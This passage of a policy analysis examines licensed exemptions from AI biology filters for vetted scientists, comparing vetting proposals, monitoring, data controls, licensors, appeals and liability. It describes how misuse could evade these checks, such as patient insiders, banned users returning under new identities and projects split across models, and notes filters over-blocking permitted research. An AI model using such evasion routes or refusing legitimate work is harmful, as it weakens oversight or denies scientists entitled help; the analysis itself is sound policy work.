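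Neither check deals well with a patient insider. Feldman and colleagues accept that someone with a real job and a real project could slowly collect knowledge for another purpose, and that such careful misuse would be hard to detect.

### What monitoring costs in confidentiality

A developer can often detect a stolen account from a sudden change in the place, time or amount of use, without reading what the user wrote. To detect a change of project, however, software has to check the user's questions, and a person has to read some of those it can't classify confidently.

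Across its five cases, Anthropic learned from users' messages the central idea of an unpublished grant application, the source of one project's funding and the contents of progress reports to a national programme. It shared its findings on the chikungunya project with government authorities and other AI companies. It argues that researchers' inadvertent disclosures can give governments early warning and, in extreme cases, lead to police action.

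This may be welcome when the project is a weapon. But Anthropic could not tell whether these projects were weapons, and the same people would also see an honest scientist's unpublished ideas. A competitor who saw Reyes's messages could learn which drug she was testing and why it was failing. A virologist outside the United States might also hesitate to use a service whose owner could report her work to American officials.

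Feldman and colleagues see an advantage in users knowing that the developer is watching, because this may deter misuse, but it may also deter legitimate questions. If Reyes avoided asking about resistance for fear of an investigation, she would lose much of what the exemption was meant to give her, and the benefit in the break-even condition would shrink even though she still had access.

A developer's records of conversations with exempted biologists would be dangerous if stolen, because they would contain many of the answers that the filter withholds from the public, along with the biologists' names. Keeping the records longer would help reviewers notice gradual changes, but it would also increase the amount of material a thief could take.

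## How could a licensed exemption be designed?

A licensed exemption has to specify who may use it, for which questions, for how long and where. Several proposals published in 2026 cover some of these decisions, ranging from having universities vouch for their scientists to withholding the most dangerous answers from everyone. None reports testing its access rules on real applicants.

Most of the proposals were written for biological AI tools, which learn from data such as protein sequences and produce predictions or designs. A general model like Claude also gives advice, and some of the checks are harder to apply to advice.

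### Universities that vouch for their scientists

Feldman and colleagues note that software can recognize a design that resembles a known pathogen but cannot reliably predict whether a new protein would be harmful. They therefore want developers to pay more attention to who is using a tool. Their paper, *Know Your Scientist*, divides the checks into three tiers.

In the first tier, institutions vouch for researchers. Marta Reyes, the virologist testing a drug against H5N1, would apply to her university instead of the AI developer. The university would confirm her identity and role, check her name against government exclusion lists and vouch for her planned use. The developer would then grant access if the university was on its list of trusted institutions. A visiting or independent scientist would need an institution to sponsor them and take responsibility for any misuse. Feldman and colleagues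 treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, though a university might simply not want the liability.

The second tier is output screening. While Reyes works, software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a match doesn't fit her declared purpose, the developer can freeze the design until a person reviews it.

The third tier is monitoring over time. Software adds up weaker signals, such as repeated flags or access at unexpected times, and alerts a reviewer once their total passes a threshold.

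The university can vouch for Reyes's planned use without asking its biosafety committee to examine the experiment, in which case output screening relies on the purpose she declared. Screening also needs a sequence to compare, and much of what Reyes would ask a general model wouldn't produce one. Monitoring would work for both kinds of AI, but nobody yet knows where to set the threshold.

### Where the banking analogy fails

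Feldman and colleagues took this structure from the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out under anti-money-laundering rules. Banks also share information about suspicious customers. Feldman and colleagues want AI developers to keep a similar shared list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, because a banned user could otherwise move to another company.

Such a list depends on reliable identity checks. Anthropic banned people connected with the chikungunya project, but they soon came back under new identities, and a list of their old ones would not have stopped them. A shared list also needs a way to correct mistakes, but Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each developer.

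The comparison with banking fails in several ways. The law requires banks to make these checks, while AI developers would make them voluntarily, and a developer that skipped them might win customers from more careful rivals. A bank also vets its own customers, and regulators can punish it if it vets them poorly. *Know Your Scientist* leaves most of the vetting to the university, which would mainly be penalized for carelessness by losing access to the tools.

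Banks also have far more cases to learn from than AI developers do. Money laundering is common enough for banks to know what it usually looks like. AI developers have almost no confirmed cases of biological misuse, so they would have to guess which patterns are suspicious. The lack of cases would also make it hard to tune the thresholds against experience, which Feldman and colleagues accept is necessary.

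The most important difference is how much harm can result from missing someone. Anti-money-laundering rules do not rely on banks catching everything, and an economy can survive some laundered money. A single user missed by a developer could, in the worst case, cause an epidemic. A bank may also be able to freeze funds before they leave an account, but a developer cannot take back an answer.

### Checks that rise with the risk

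*Know Your Scientist* lets each developer decide how strict to be. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a more specific scale in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They interviewed people who had set up or considered access controls for six biological resources, then consulted 15 others and held a workshop on a draft.

In Carter and Butchello's framework, the strictness of the check depends on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. Someone who downloads a full model, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training), can remove its safeguards, retrain it and pass on copies, and the developer cannot recall it. Someone who uses the model through an application programming interface (API) only sends requests to the developer's computers. The framework allows lighter checks for API users because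 the developer can monitor their use and stop it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
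| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, Reyes would need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution. To show she had a reason to use the tool, she might also take a video call or present official identification, and point to her publications. For a specific project, the developer would check documents such as her grant and could contact someone else at the university who knew her plans.

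Google DeepMind already divides access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, in a similar way. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. A company may do this for commercial reasons as well as for safety, so the example shows that dividing access this way is practical but not that it prevents misuse.

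The checks for level 4 downloads give better evidence about a project than a researcher's own description, because some of the evidence comes from a funder or a colleague. But a grant shows only that someone wanted to pay for the work, not that anyone judged it safe. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that when a customer orders a dangerous sequence, DNA suppliers often ask for more, including a biosafety officer's signature.

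The framework also depends on someone assigning the right level. Carter and Butchello would consider a higher level for tools that were trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or work across many organisms. But there is no established method for turning these factors into a level, and developers will often have to rate their own tools. A developer who wants many users has a reason to choose a low level, much as Reyes has a reason to classify her own experiment as harmless.

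Another objection is that access controls could hurt scientists' careers. Academic laboratories build many of these tools, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, argues that universities reward researchers for releasing code and weights openly. Most committees would give little credit for a tool released under access controls, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host it. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who control access and to pay for shared platforms, which would help with laboratories' costs but not with researchers' promotion.

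This scale works poorly for a general model such as Fable 5, which can help with both homework and advanced virology. A single risk level for the whole model would be too strict for most questions or too lax for a few, so a developer would have to rate topics or functions separately.

### Keeping the most sensitive data in place

Access controls on a tool do little good if someone can train an equivalent one. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controls on the data used to train biological models. Its companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the technical controls.

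The evidence for this approach comes from two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain virus data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the companion paper's authors later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it improved on tasks involving those viruses. Leaving out data therefore seems to work only until someone obtains the data and trains the model on it.

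The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL). The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the numbers do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs and download limits |
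| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which hosts they infect | Verified identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as resistance to treatment | Approval of the intended use and a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening before access and a more closely monitored secure environment |

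*Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that about 1% of biological data would face extra restrictions. Reyes's measurements of how H5N1 responds to her drug would probably be in that 1%, at BDL-3.

A trusted research environment is a set of secure computers where approved scientists can analyse data without removing it. If another virologist wanted to use Reyes's measurements, he would sign an agreement limiting him to an approved project, then send his analysis code to the secure computers and run it there. The computers would accept no incoming internet connections, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them to him. If he trained a model on the most hazardous data, he could use it inside the environment but not export its weights.

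Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these precedents do not include large-scale AI training, which needs far more computing power. They want Congress to fund a shared environment because small laboratories could not afford their own.

This design limits what a malicious scientist can take if identity checks fail to catch him. He can still learn something from his results, but he cannot leave with the dataset or a model trained on it. The operator can also detect some misuse without reading a scientist's work, for instance by noticing a large download in the week before he leaves his job. It could also plant decoy records that an honest project would have no reason to open. The final check on results is less reliable because the reviewer has to recognize a dangerous finding that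 may be new.

Bloomfield and colleagues also identify a weakness in their premise that a model needs laboratory measurements linking a virus's genes to its behaviour before it can predict the most dangerous traits. Some models already predict how well a virus will grow or spread from genetic sequences alone. If these models keep improving, controls on laboratory measurements will protect less. Jaime Yassif of NTI calls it an open question whether data controls can cover only human pathogens or must extend further.

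The controls would apply only to new data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu supports access for legitimate researchers but opposes anonymous, untraceable downloads. It is often too late to control existing data, and anyone can retrain a model on online data that its developers had excluded.

Outbreaks create another difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak, because fast sharing saves lives. Officials would have to decide whether H5N1 in American cattle qualified. If they lifted the restrictions, Reyes's measurements would become public, and officials could not make them secret again when the outbreak ended.

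A scientist may need data from several agencies with different rules. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes that US agencies replace their separate data agreements with one tiered agreement, and that the Department of Energy lead a pilot to connect their collections. This could spare scientists repeated applications, but a mistaken approval might then give access to more than one collection.

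### Answers that nobody gets

A developer can also limit the damage from a mistaken exemption by withholding some answers from everyone, including vetted scientists, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for the most dangerous topics in their BioTIER benchmark. They also recommend removing this material from the training data, so that the model can reveal less if someone gets past the filter.

This is the only proposal that withholds the most dangerous answers from a patient insider with a real job and a plausible project, even if he passes every check. The developer would not have to determine his intentions, because the rule is the same for everyone.

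The drawback is that a few honest scientists also need those answers. For example, one of BioTIER's closed topics is evading DNA synthesis screening. Carter and Butchello describe a small organization that built an AI tool to find weaknesses in this screening and considered sharing it with vetted researchers to help improve it. Under BioTIER's rule, a general model would refuse to help those researchers. They could work directly with the DNA companies, so the loss may be tolerable as long as the list of closed topics stays short.

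BioTIER also labels questions about select agents, such as H5N1. A developer could use this label to keep those questions blocked even for verified scientists, so Reyes could pass the developer's vetting and the model would still refuse to discuss her virus. Her laboratory has passed a federal inspection and the FBI has checked her records, so there is more evidence about her than about most biologists. It would make more sense for the developer to use the label as a reason to ask for that evidence.

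Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that shared logins, impostors, uneven oversight and hidden intentions would complicate access for verified scientists. A short list of closed topics reduces the harm from these failures but does not make them less likely.

### The choices these designs share

The table compares what each proposal would approve, unlock and control.

| | Feldman and colleagues | Carter and Butchello | Bloomfield and colleagues | Marshall and colleagues |
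|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what gets approval | A person, through an institution | A person, or a project for the riskiest downloads | A person and, at higher levels, a use | A person under institutional oversight |
| What it unlocks | A tool, with suspicious outputs held for review | A tool | Data | Dual-use topics, perhaps without select agents |
| Where the work happens | On the developer's computers | Online or on the user's own computers | In a secure environment for the highest levels | Not specified |

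A developer could grant an exemption to a person, a laboratory or a project. Approving a person is simplest, because the developer can verify an identity once and attach a security key to it, but the approval then covers any project that person starts. Approving a laboratory, as with the laboratory tokens in SecureDNA, lets a new student begin work without a separate application and makes the head of the laboratory responsible for the group. Approving a project lets the developer check a researcher's questions against the approved work. It also means more paperwork, because the researcher has to report changes that would not matter to a licence held by a person or a laboratory.

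**A fixed term or a standing licence.** None of the four proposals sets an expiry date. Feldman and colleagues expect most scientists to make one request and then work without interruption, which amounts to a standing licence. Suppose three of a laboratory's 12 members leave and are replaced each year, and nobody closes the old accounts. After three years, nine former members would still have access. If every exemption expired after a year, no more than about three would. A university that closed accounts promptly would have no former members with access, so an expiry date mainly protects against careless institutions. It also gives the developer a regular occasion to drop a restriction that open-weight models have made pointless.

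An exemption could lift every block or only those on named topics. Lifting every block is easy to administer and spares scientists from false positives, but anyone who steals the account also gets past every block. Lifting only the blocks on named topics limits what a thief can access, but the developer then needs a classifier to tell permitted topics from others, and it will sometimes be wrong. A vaccine researcher with permission to ask about immunity could still have harmless questions refused because they resemble questions about transmission.

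**Any device or a controlled environment.** A secure environment is most useful for protecting things that are valuable in bulk, such as datasets, model weights and thousands of protein designs. It protects a conversation less well, because a scientist can remember an important answer or photograph the screen. Requiring a secure environment for every question would be a large burden with little benefit. A registered device or hardware key would stop many thieves with much less burden.

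### One vaccine laboratory, two exemptions

Suppose Daniel Osei, a colleague of Reyes, runs a 12-person laboratory developing an H5N1 vaccine. He could work under a narrow exemption for one project or a broad one for the whole university.

For the narrow exemption, Osei sends the AI developer a summary of his plan and his biosafety committee's decision. The developer approves six named people for a year. They can ask about H5N1 vaccine design and the immune response to the virus, but all other blocks remain.

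Under the broad exemption, the university vouches for all its life scientists. While they work there, they can get every answer the developer allows verified researchers, without anyone having to describe a project.

In the second month, one of the six, a student, finds that the same vaccine method might work against H7N9, another bird flu virus. Under the narrow exemption, the filter would block her questions until the developer approved an amendment, whereas the broad exemption would let her continue immediately. If amendments take weeks, Osei will probably describe his next project as "vaccines against respiratory viruses" to avoid needing them. The exemption would then be broad in practice, and the developer would still have the extra paperwork.

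In the fifth month, a chemist in another building who has no virology project asks the model detailed questions about how H5N1 escapes immunity. The narrow exemption would not cover him, because he is not one of the six people it names. Under the broad exemption, the model answers him, but the developer has no declared project to compare his questions with. He may just be curious or planning to join Osei's group. If he is dangerous, only monitoring could reveal it, and the developer would have to pick out his questions from those of hundreds of colleagues.

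The broad exemption also leaves the developer unaware of whether anyone has reviewed Osei's own experiments.

In the ninth month, one of the six approved researchers asks which changes in the virus would defeat the vaccine. Vaccine developers need to know this to keep their vaccine working as the virus evolves. If she wanted to make such a virus instead, her intent would go undetected under either exemption. The narrow one might even make her seem more trustworthy, because her questions match an approved plan. A rule that closed the topic to everyone would stop her, but also keep her honest colleagues from preparing for new strains.

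A developer could combine the two exemptions. Users would need only their university to vouch for them for most professional biology, and would need project approval only for a short list of topics, such as changes that help a virus escape immunity. Osei's student could then ask most of her H7N9 questions immediately, while the chemist would have to explain why he needed answers on the listed topics. Carter and Butchello's checks similarly increase with risk, but they apply to whole tools rather than individual questions. The list would have to stay short, because a long one would bring back the delays of the narrow exemption.

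### Using a registration or review that already exists

None of the four proposals makes access to an AI model depend directly on a select agent registration or a favourable review of a dangerous experiment, although some come close. Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program as a model for dividing work between government and universities. They also suggest that agencies such as NIH could make funding conditional on universities vetting researchers' access to biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello would look at grant documents and institutional oversight for the riskiest downloads.

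A direct link is therefore an inference from these designs and the existing licensing rules. In Reyes's case, her university's responsible official already knows which select agents she may handle and when her federal approval expires. With her consent, the official could send the AI developer a signed statement of those facts, along with the decision on her H5N1 project. The developer would unlock the topics the project needs until the approval or the project ended, whichever came first. If the government withdrew her approval, the official would tell the developer to end her access.

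The university would have little extra work, and the developer would rely on checks that specialists had already made. The statement would still not show what Reyes intended to do with the answers. Collecting many such statements would also create a security problem, because the AI company would then hold a partial list of where dangerous pathogens are kept. The developer could avoid most of this risk by recording only that the official had confirmed the approval, the permitted topics and the end date.

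Registration to hold dangerous pathogens should be only one of the ways to qualify, since scientists who work entirely on computers don't need it. If AI developers accepted only registration, some laboratories might register for pathogens they didn't need in order to get better answers from a model, and more places would then hold dangerous pathogens.

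## Who should grant exemptions, and who would be left out?

In December 2026, the AI company decides whether Marta Reyes gets an exemption, because it controls the model and US law doesn't assign the decision to anyone else. Her university, a government agency or an independent body that several AI companies agreed to trust could decide instead.

| Licensor | What it knows | Expertise | Legal power | Who can challenge it |
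|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | What the user asks its own model | Strong on the model, uneven on pathogens | Contract only | Customers, mainly by leaving |
| University | The person, the laboratory and the project | A biosafety committee, if it has one | Can discipline its staff | Funders and AI companies |
| Government agency | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | Strong on pathogens | Can compel answers and punish lies | Courts, auditors and legislators |
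| Independent body | What applicants and companies send it | Whatever it hires | Only what companies agree to | Its board and funders |

They also have different reasons to say yes or no.

### The AI company

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that safe access to advanced biology requires "account and institutional signals" to show that a user is legitimate, plus stored records that can reveal misuse. The AI company is the only one of the four that already holds the account data and the records.

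It may also have its own biologists. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans early drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. This gives it expertise but also a conflict of interest, because if Reyes left her university to start a drug company, she would have to describe her unpublished project to a firm with its own drug programmes.

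An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company's laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Qubit's *Biológiai kísérletekre alkalmas laboratóriumot nyitott az Anthropic, ahol az AI ötleteit tesztelhetik* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs no clinical trials, partly because it doesn't want to compete with customers such as Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. That should reassure large drug companies more than new ones.

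Anthropic also earns money from the customers it admits, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Commercial pressure could obviously lead it to admit too many people. It could also make vetting too generous to drug companies and too strict for everyone else, because a large customer brings in far more revenue than a small one, while a disaster would cost the company about as much whichever of them caused it. No published figures show whether this happens, and approval rates by type of applicant would be a useful first step toward finding out.

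The virologist Kristian Andersen disputes how Anthropic judges pathogen research. He said many, if not all, of the experiments in the company's September report were basic biology, according to Dnews.

### The university

Feldman and colleagues make the case for the university in *Know Your Scientist*, which proposes that institutions vouch for their researchers. The university knows more about Reyes and her experiment than anyone else who might grant the exemption. But it also has a financial interest in approving her, since better AI tools could help her win grants.

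A university can also have reasons to refuse a researcher. Under the contract for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, the university could have to pay for a researcher's misconduct. A cautious legal office might accept that risk for a famous virologist with large grants but decline it for a junior scientist whose project is just as safe. If so, the university's interest in grants would affect which scientists could apply.

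### A government agency

Only a government can search intelligence files or send someone to prison for lying on an application. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. Their article suggests the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a possible focal point. But Inglesby was talking about reviewing models, and someone would still have to decide which scientists may use them.

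Governments have less experience judging customers than judging pathogens. Edward You, then an FBI agent, helped prepare the 2010 federal guidance for companies that make DNA to order. He recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had to work out what people were ordering and why, but did "much less" on intent. He would now invite people who understand logistics and the relationship between customers and vendors. A licensing office staffed only by virologists could also give too little attention to intent.

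The state also wants to use these models for its own biodefence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), for example, describes a new British laboratory. According to the official statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

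If the British government also licensed scientists, it would judge applications from a laboratory it had founded and from that laboratory's competitors. It would have little reason to refuse its own defence researchers, whose work outsiders can seldom check.

Officials and AI companies also know each other well. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and praised the new laboratory, used to advise the British prime minister on AI, as Reid (2026) notes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a licensing agency would need rules about moves between government and industry for applicants to trust it.

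### An independent body

If several AI companies sent their warnings to an independent body, it might notice a user the others miss, one who had split a dangerous project between the companies' models.

This option seems to have fewer advocates in print. The nearest proposal may be from SecureDNA's designers, who suggested that scientists without a biosafety officer could use a commercial vetting service. The British laboratory will be an independent nonprofit and expects access to several companies' models, but its job is research. If it also vetted outside scientists, it would decide who could become a customer of the companies that supply its models.

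If a shared body granted exemptions, each decision would matter more because it would apply to every participating company's model. A mistake could shut an honest scientist out of all the models or give an impostor access to all of them.

The four could also divide the work. Reyes's university could confirm her job and her approved project, and a government agency could check records that nobody else can see. The independent body could hear appeals and test the vetting with invented applicants, while the AI company kept the usage records and the power to end her access. This would use each one's strengths, but an application passing through four offices could take months.

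Anthropic already grants exemptions in cybersecurity through a three-tier programme for security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within days. Applications for the middle tier may take weeks, but qualifying organizations can use the lowest tier while they wait. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier, which covers tests on systems such as power grids. A biology programme could use the same arrangement to keep most applicants out of the slowest queue.

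### Who is left out

An independent biologist has almost nowhere to apply for an exemption. OpenAI's programmes are for organizations, and Anthropic says access to its Mythos models goes to vetted organizations.

Access is more open in cybersecurity. Individuals with a record of reporting software flaws may qualify for Anthropic's lowest tier, though not for the middle one. In Anthropic's 50-attempt test of planning and carrying out cyberattacks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded four times with the lowest tier's safeguards, which intervened in the other 46 attempts. With the middle tier's safeguards, it succeeded 34 times and was never blocked. The lowest tier is for defence, so its blocks were largely intended.

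In the lowest tier, a public record of responsible work can substitute for an employer. A biologist's publications might serve the same purpose.

**Small companies.** OpenAI asks applicants for Trusted Access for Biology Research to declare which of several controls against insider threats they have. These include separating the duties of people with privileged roles and naming someone to watch for insider threats. In a company of three scientists, that person would be one of the scientists being monitored. The form does not explain whether OpenAI refuses applicants who lack a control. OpenAI's biodefence programme does invite small companies.

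Under Anthropic's terms, discounted subscriptions are for principal investigators or their equivalents at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes, and do not lift the biology block.

Students get these subscriptions only if the head of their laboratory adds them. University exemptions would probably work similarly, so a student who changed laboratories or fell out with her supervisor could lose the tool mid-project.

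**Scientists in poorer countries.** Anthropic offers the subscriptions around the world, and OpenAI's biodefence programme accepts proposals from any country. Neither rule excludes a scientist for being poor, but a careful virologist at a small university with no biosafety committee, in a country with no pathogen licensing, would have much less evidence to show than Reyes. The more an AI company relies on existing paperwork, the more it favours scientists in countries that already produce it.

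**Scientists in countries treated as security risks could be left out.** Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries. Its free credits for scientific research also exclude legal residents of China and several other jurisdictions, according to Yangmao AI, a site that lists free software offers. Because that wording refers to residence, it would exclude an American living in Shanghai, while a Chinese citizen living in Boston might qualify.

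One of the scientists Anthropic banned in 2026 was planning bird flu experiments from a region the company does not support. Wain-Hobson quotes the company as saying the work took place in a "credible institutional context". The scientist's institution might have helped them pass an ordinary vetting process, but Anthropic's country rule took precedence.

The case for denying exemptions by country is that a government can take even an honest scientist's results. Most scientists in the Soviet weapons organization Biopreparat did not know its purpose. But most of the research that Anthropic found at institutions in adversarial states was ordinary civilian science. A country rule shuts out the scientists doing this work in order to stop a few others, and some of those shut out may be the first to see the next outbreak.

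The scientists these rules exclude have said little in print. Andersen works at an American institute. To protect the scientists it banned, Anthropic withheld their names, which also left reporters with no easy way to ask for their side.

### Do the blocks affect much ordinary biology?

One reply to these complaints is that exclusion does little harm to most biologists, because the blocks and the exemptions both concern a small part of biology. There is good evidence for this at most AI companies, since most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions in the BioTIER benchmark. Jassi Pannu, who helped design the proposed data controls, estimates that about 1% of biological data would need extra restrictions.

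The reply is much weaker for Anthropic, because Fable's blocks on professional biology and drug development limit chemists as well as biologists to the Opus models. Anthropic confirmed this in August 2026. A chemist designing a cancer drug therefore needed an exemption to use Fable, the stronger model, even if her work involved no pathogens.

She may not have lost much, since Opus with its safeguards off scored almost as well as Mythos on protein design, and open-weight models may be only a few months behind. So Anthropic's block affects many scientists, but it may not hinder each of them much yet. It would hinder them more if the gap between the models widened.

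Exclusion can also reduce what AI companies know. If a scientist in an unsupported country runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody monitors her questions.

### Refusals, bans and appeals

Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to warn users, restrict their access or end it if it suspects a violation, even without proof. The policy also states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, which should protect Reyes if the filter repeatedly flags her questions about resistance.

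Scientists have few guarantees when an AI company refuses them an exemption. OpenAI's terms for biology access include no right to an explanation or an appeal, and OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version. Anthropic has published little about what it tells biologists it turns down. In its separate programme of free research credits, applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and decisions are "final and binding" under the official rules.

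The Federal Select Agent Program offers more protection. Federal law lists the grounds for exclusion, and people who fail the FBI check can appeal. All four appeals in 2024 failed, so the right to appeal may change few outcomes, but officials still need a legal ground for excluding someone.

AI companies have grounds for keeping some of their reasons for refusing an exemption secret. If a company told an impostor which document had given him away, he could forge a better one. The company could still tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, institution or project, and have a different person review the decision.

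Appeals also risk letting attackers in. In the invented example from earlier, vetting wrongly refused about 5,000 legitimate scientists and correctly refused nine attackers. Suppose appeals admitted 4,000 of those scientists and one of the attackers. The number of legitimate users would rise by about 4%, but the number of attackers with access would double from one to two. The reviewer therefore needs to get better evidence than the original form, for example by calling the biosafety office.

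It is unclear whether one company's refusal affects a scientist's applications to others. According to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Anthropic shared the findings of its September report with government authorities, peer organizations and industry partners. Those findings concerned accounts it had investigated, and it has not disclosed whether it passed on names. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a shared list of biologists they have refused. Feldman and colleagues want a shared list only for people who lost access for misuse, which is much safer for honest applicants than a list of everyone who failed vetting. But a company that bans people on suspicion could still put an honest scientist on the misuse list.

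### Who pays if an exempted user causes harm?

Under OpenAI's contract, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties because of "any use" of the access credentials that breaks the terms. Read literally, "any use" includes use by a dishonest employee or a thief.

The clause does not cover harm from permitted use. Suppose Reyes follows every rule and publishes a useful result, which a stranger then misuses. Nobody has broken the contract, so the clause doesn't make her university pay. The clause also only divides the cost between OpenAI and its customer, and victims could still try to sue either. The damage from an epidemic would far exceed what any university could pay, so the clause would give OpenAI the least protection in a disaster of that size.

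Courts may have to decide the rest under general law. R&D World (2026) reported that in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company of hiding risks to minors. The case does not concern biology, but the state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive personally liable. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has a separate appendix on liability for biological risks from AI models.

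### What the law requires in December 2026

American law does not appear to require people to hold a licence to ask an AI model about hazardous biology, or AI companies to vet those who ask. After Anthropic's September report, the physician Céline Gounder said that the company had acted voluntarily and that there were "no legal guardrails" (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). She is broadly right about access, but she leaves out export controls, which the US government used in 2026 to interrupt access to one of Anthropic's Mythos models.

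An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. R&D World reports that whether the order covers a model depends on its skill at hacking, as measured by a classified test. A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking could therefore fall outside the order. The order also applies to models rather than users, so it would not decide whether Reyes may use one.

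The government finished its testing framework by early August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. If a government licensed scientists in the same way, it would give them no more explanation than a private company does.

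The government's part in Anthropic's biology programme is also partly hidden. Anthropic said the two were working "in partnership" to establish it. Officials help review each applicant for the top tier of the cybersecurity programme, so they may also help review biologists, but Anthropic has not confirmed that they do. A scientist who was refused would need to know whether the government or Anthropic had made the decision, because the US Constitution requires due process from the government but generally not from private companies.

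The July 2026 policy on hazardous research does not cover most purely computational work. It provides for a federal group to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov reported that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy "will convene" the group. The group does not seem to have published anything by December.

Britain's October 2026 announcement sets up a laboratory but does not require scientists to obtain a licence. Denmark already licenses some technology that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is unclear whether its 2008 law could cover an AI model's answers. Under its published terms for biology access, OpenAI does not ask applicants for a government licence to use AI. It probably would if a large market required one, but this is only indirect evidence about the law in other countries.
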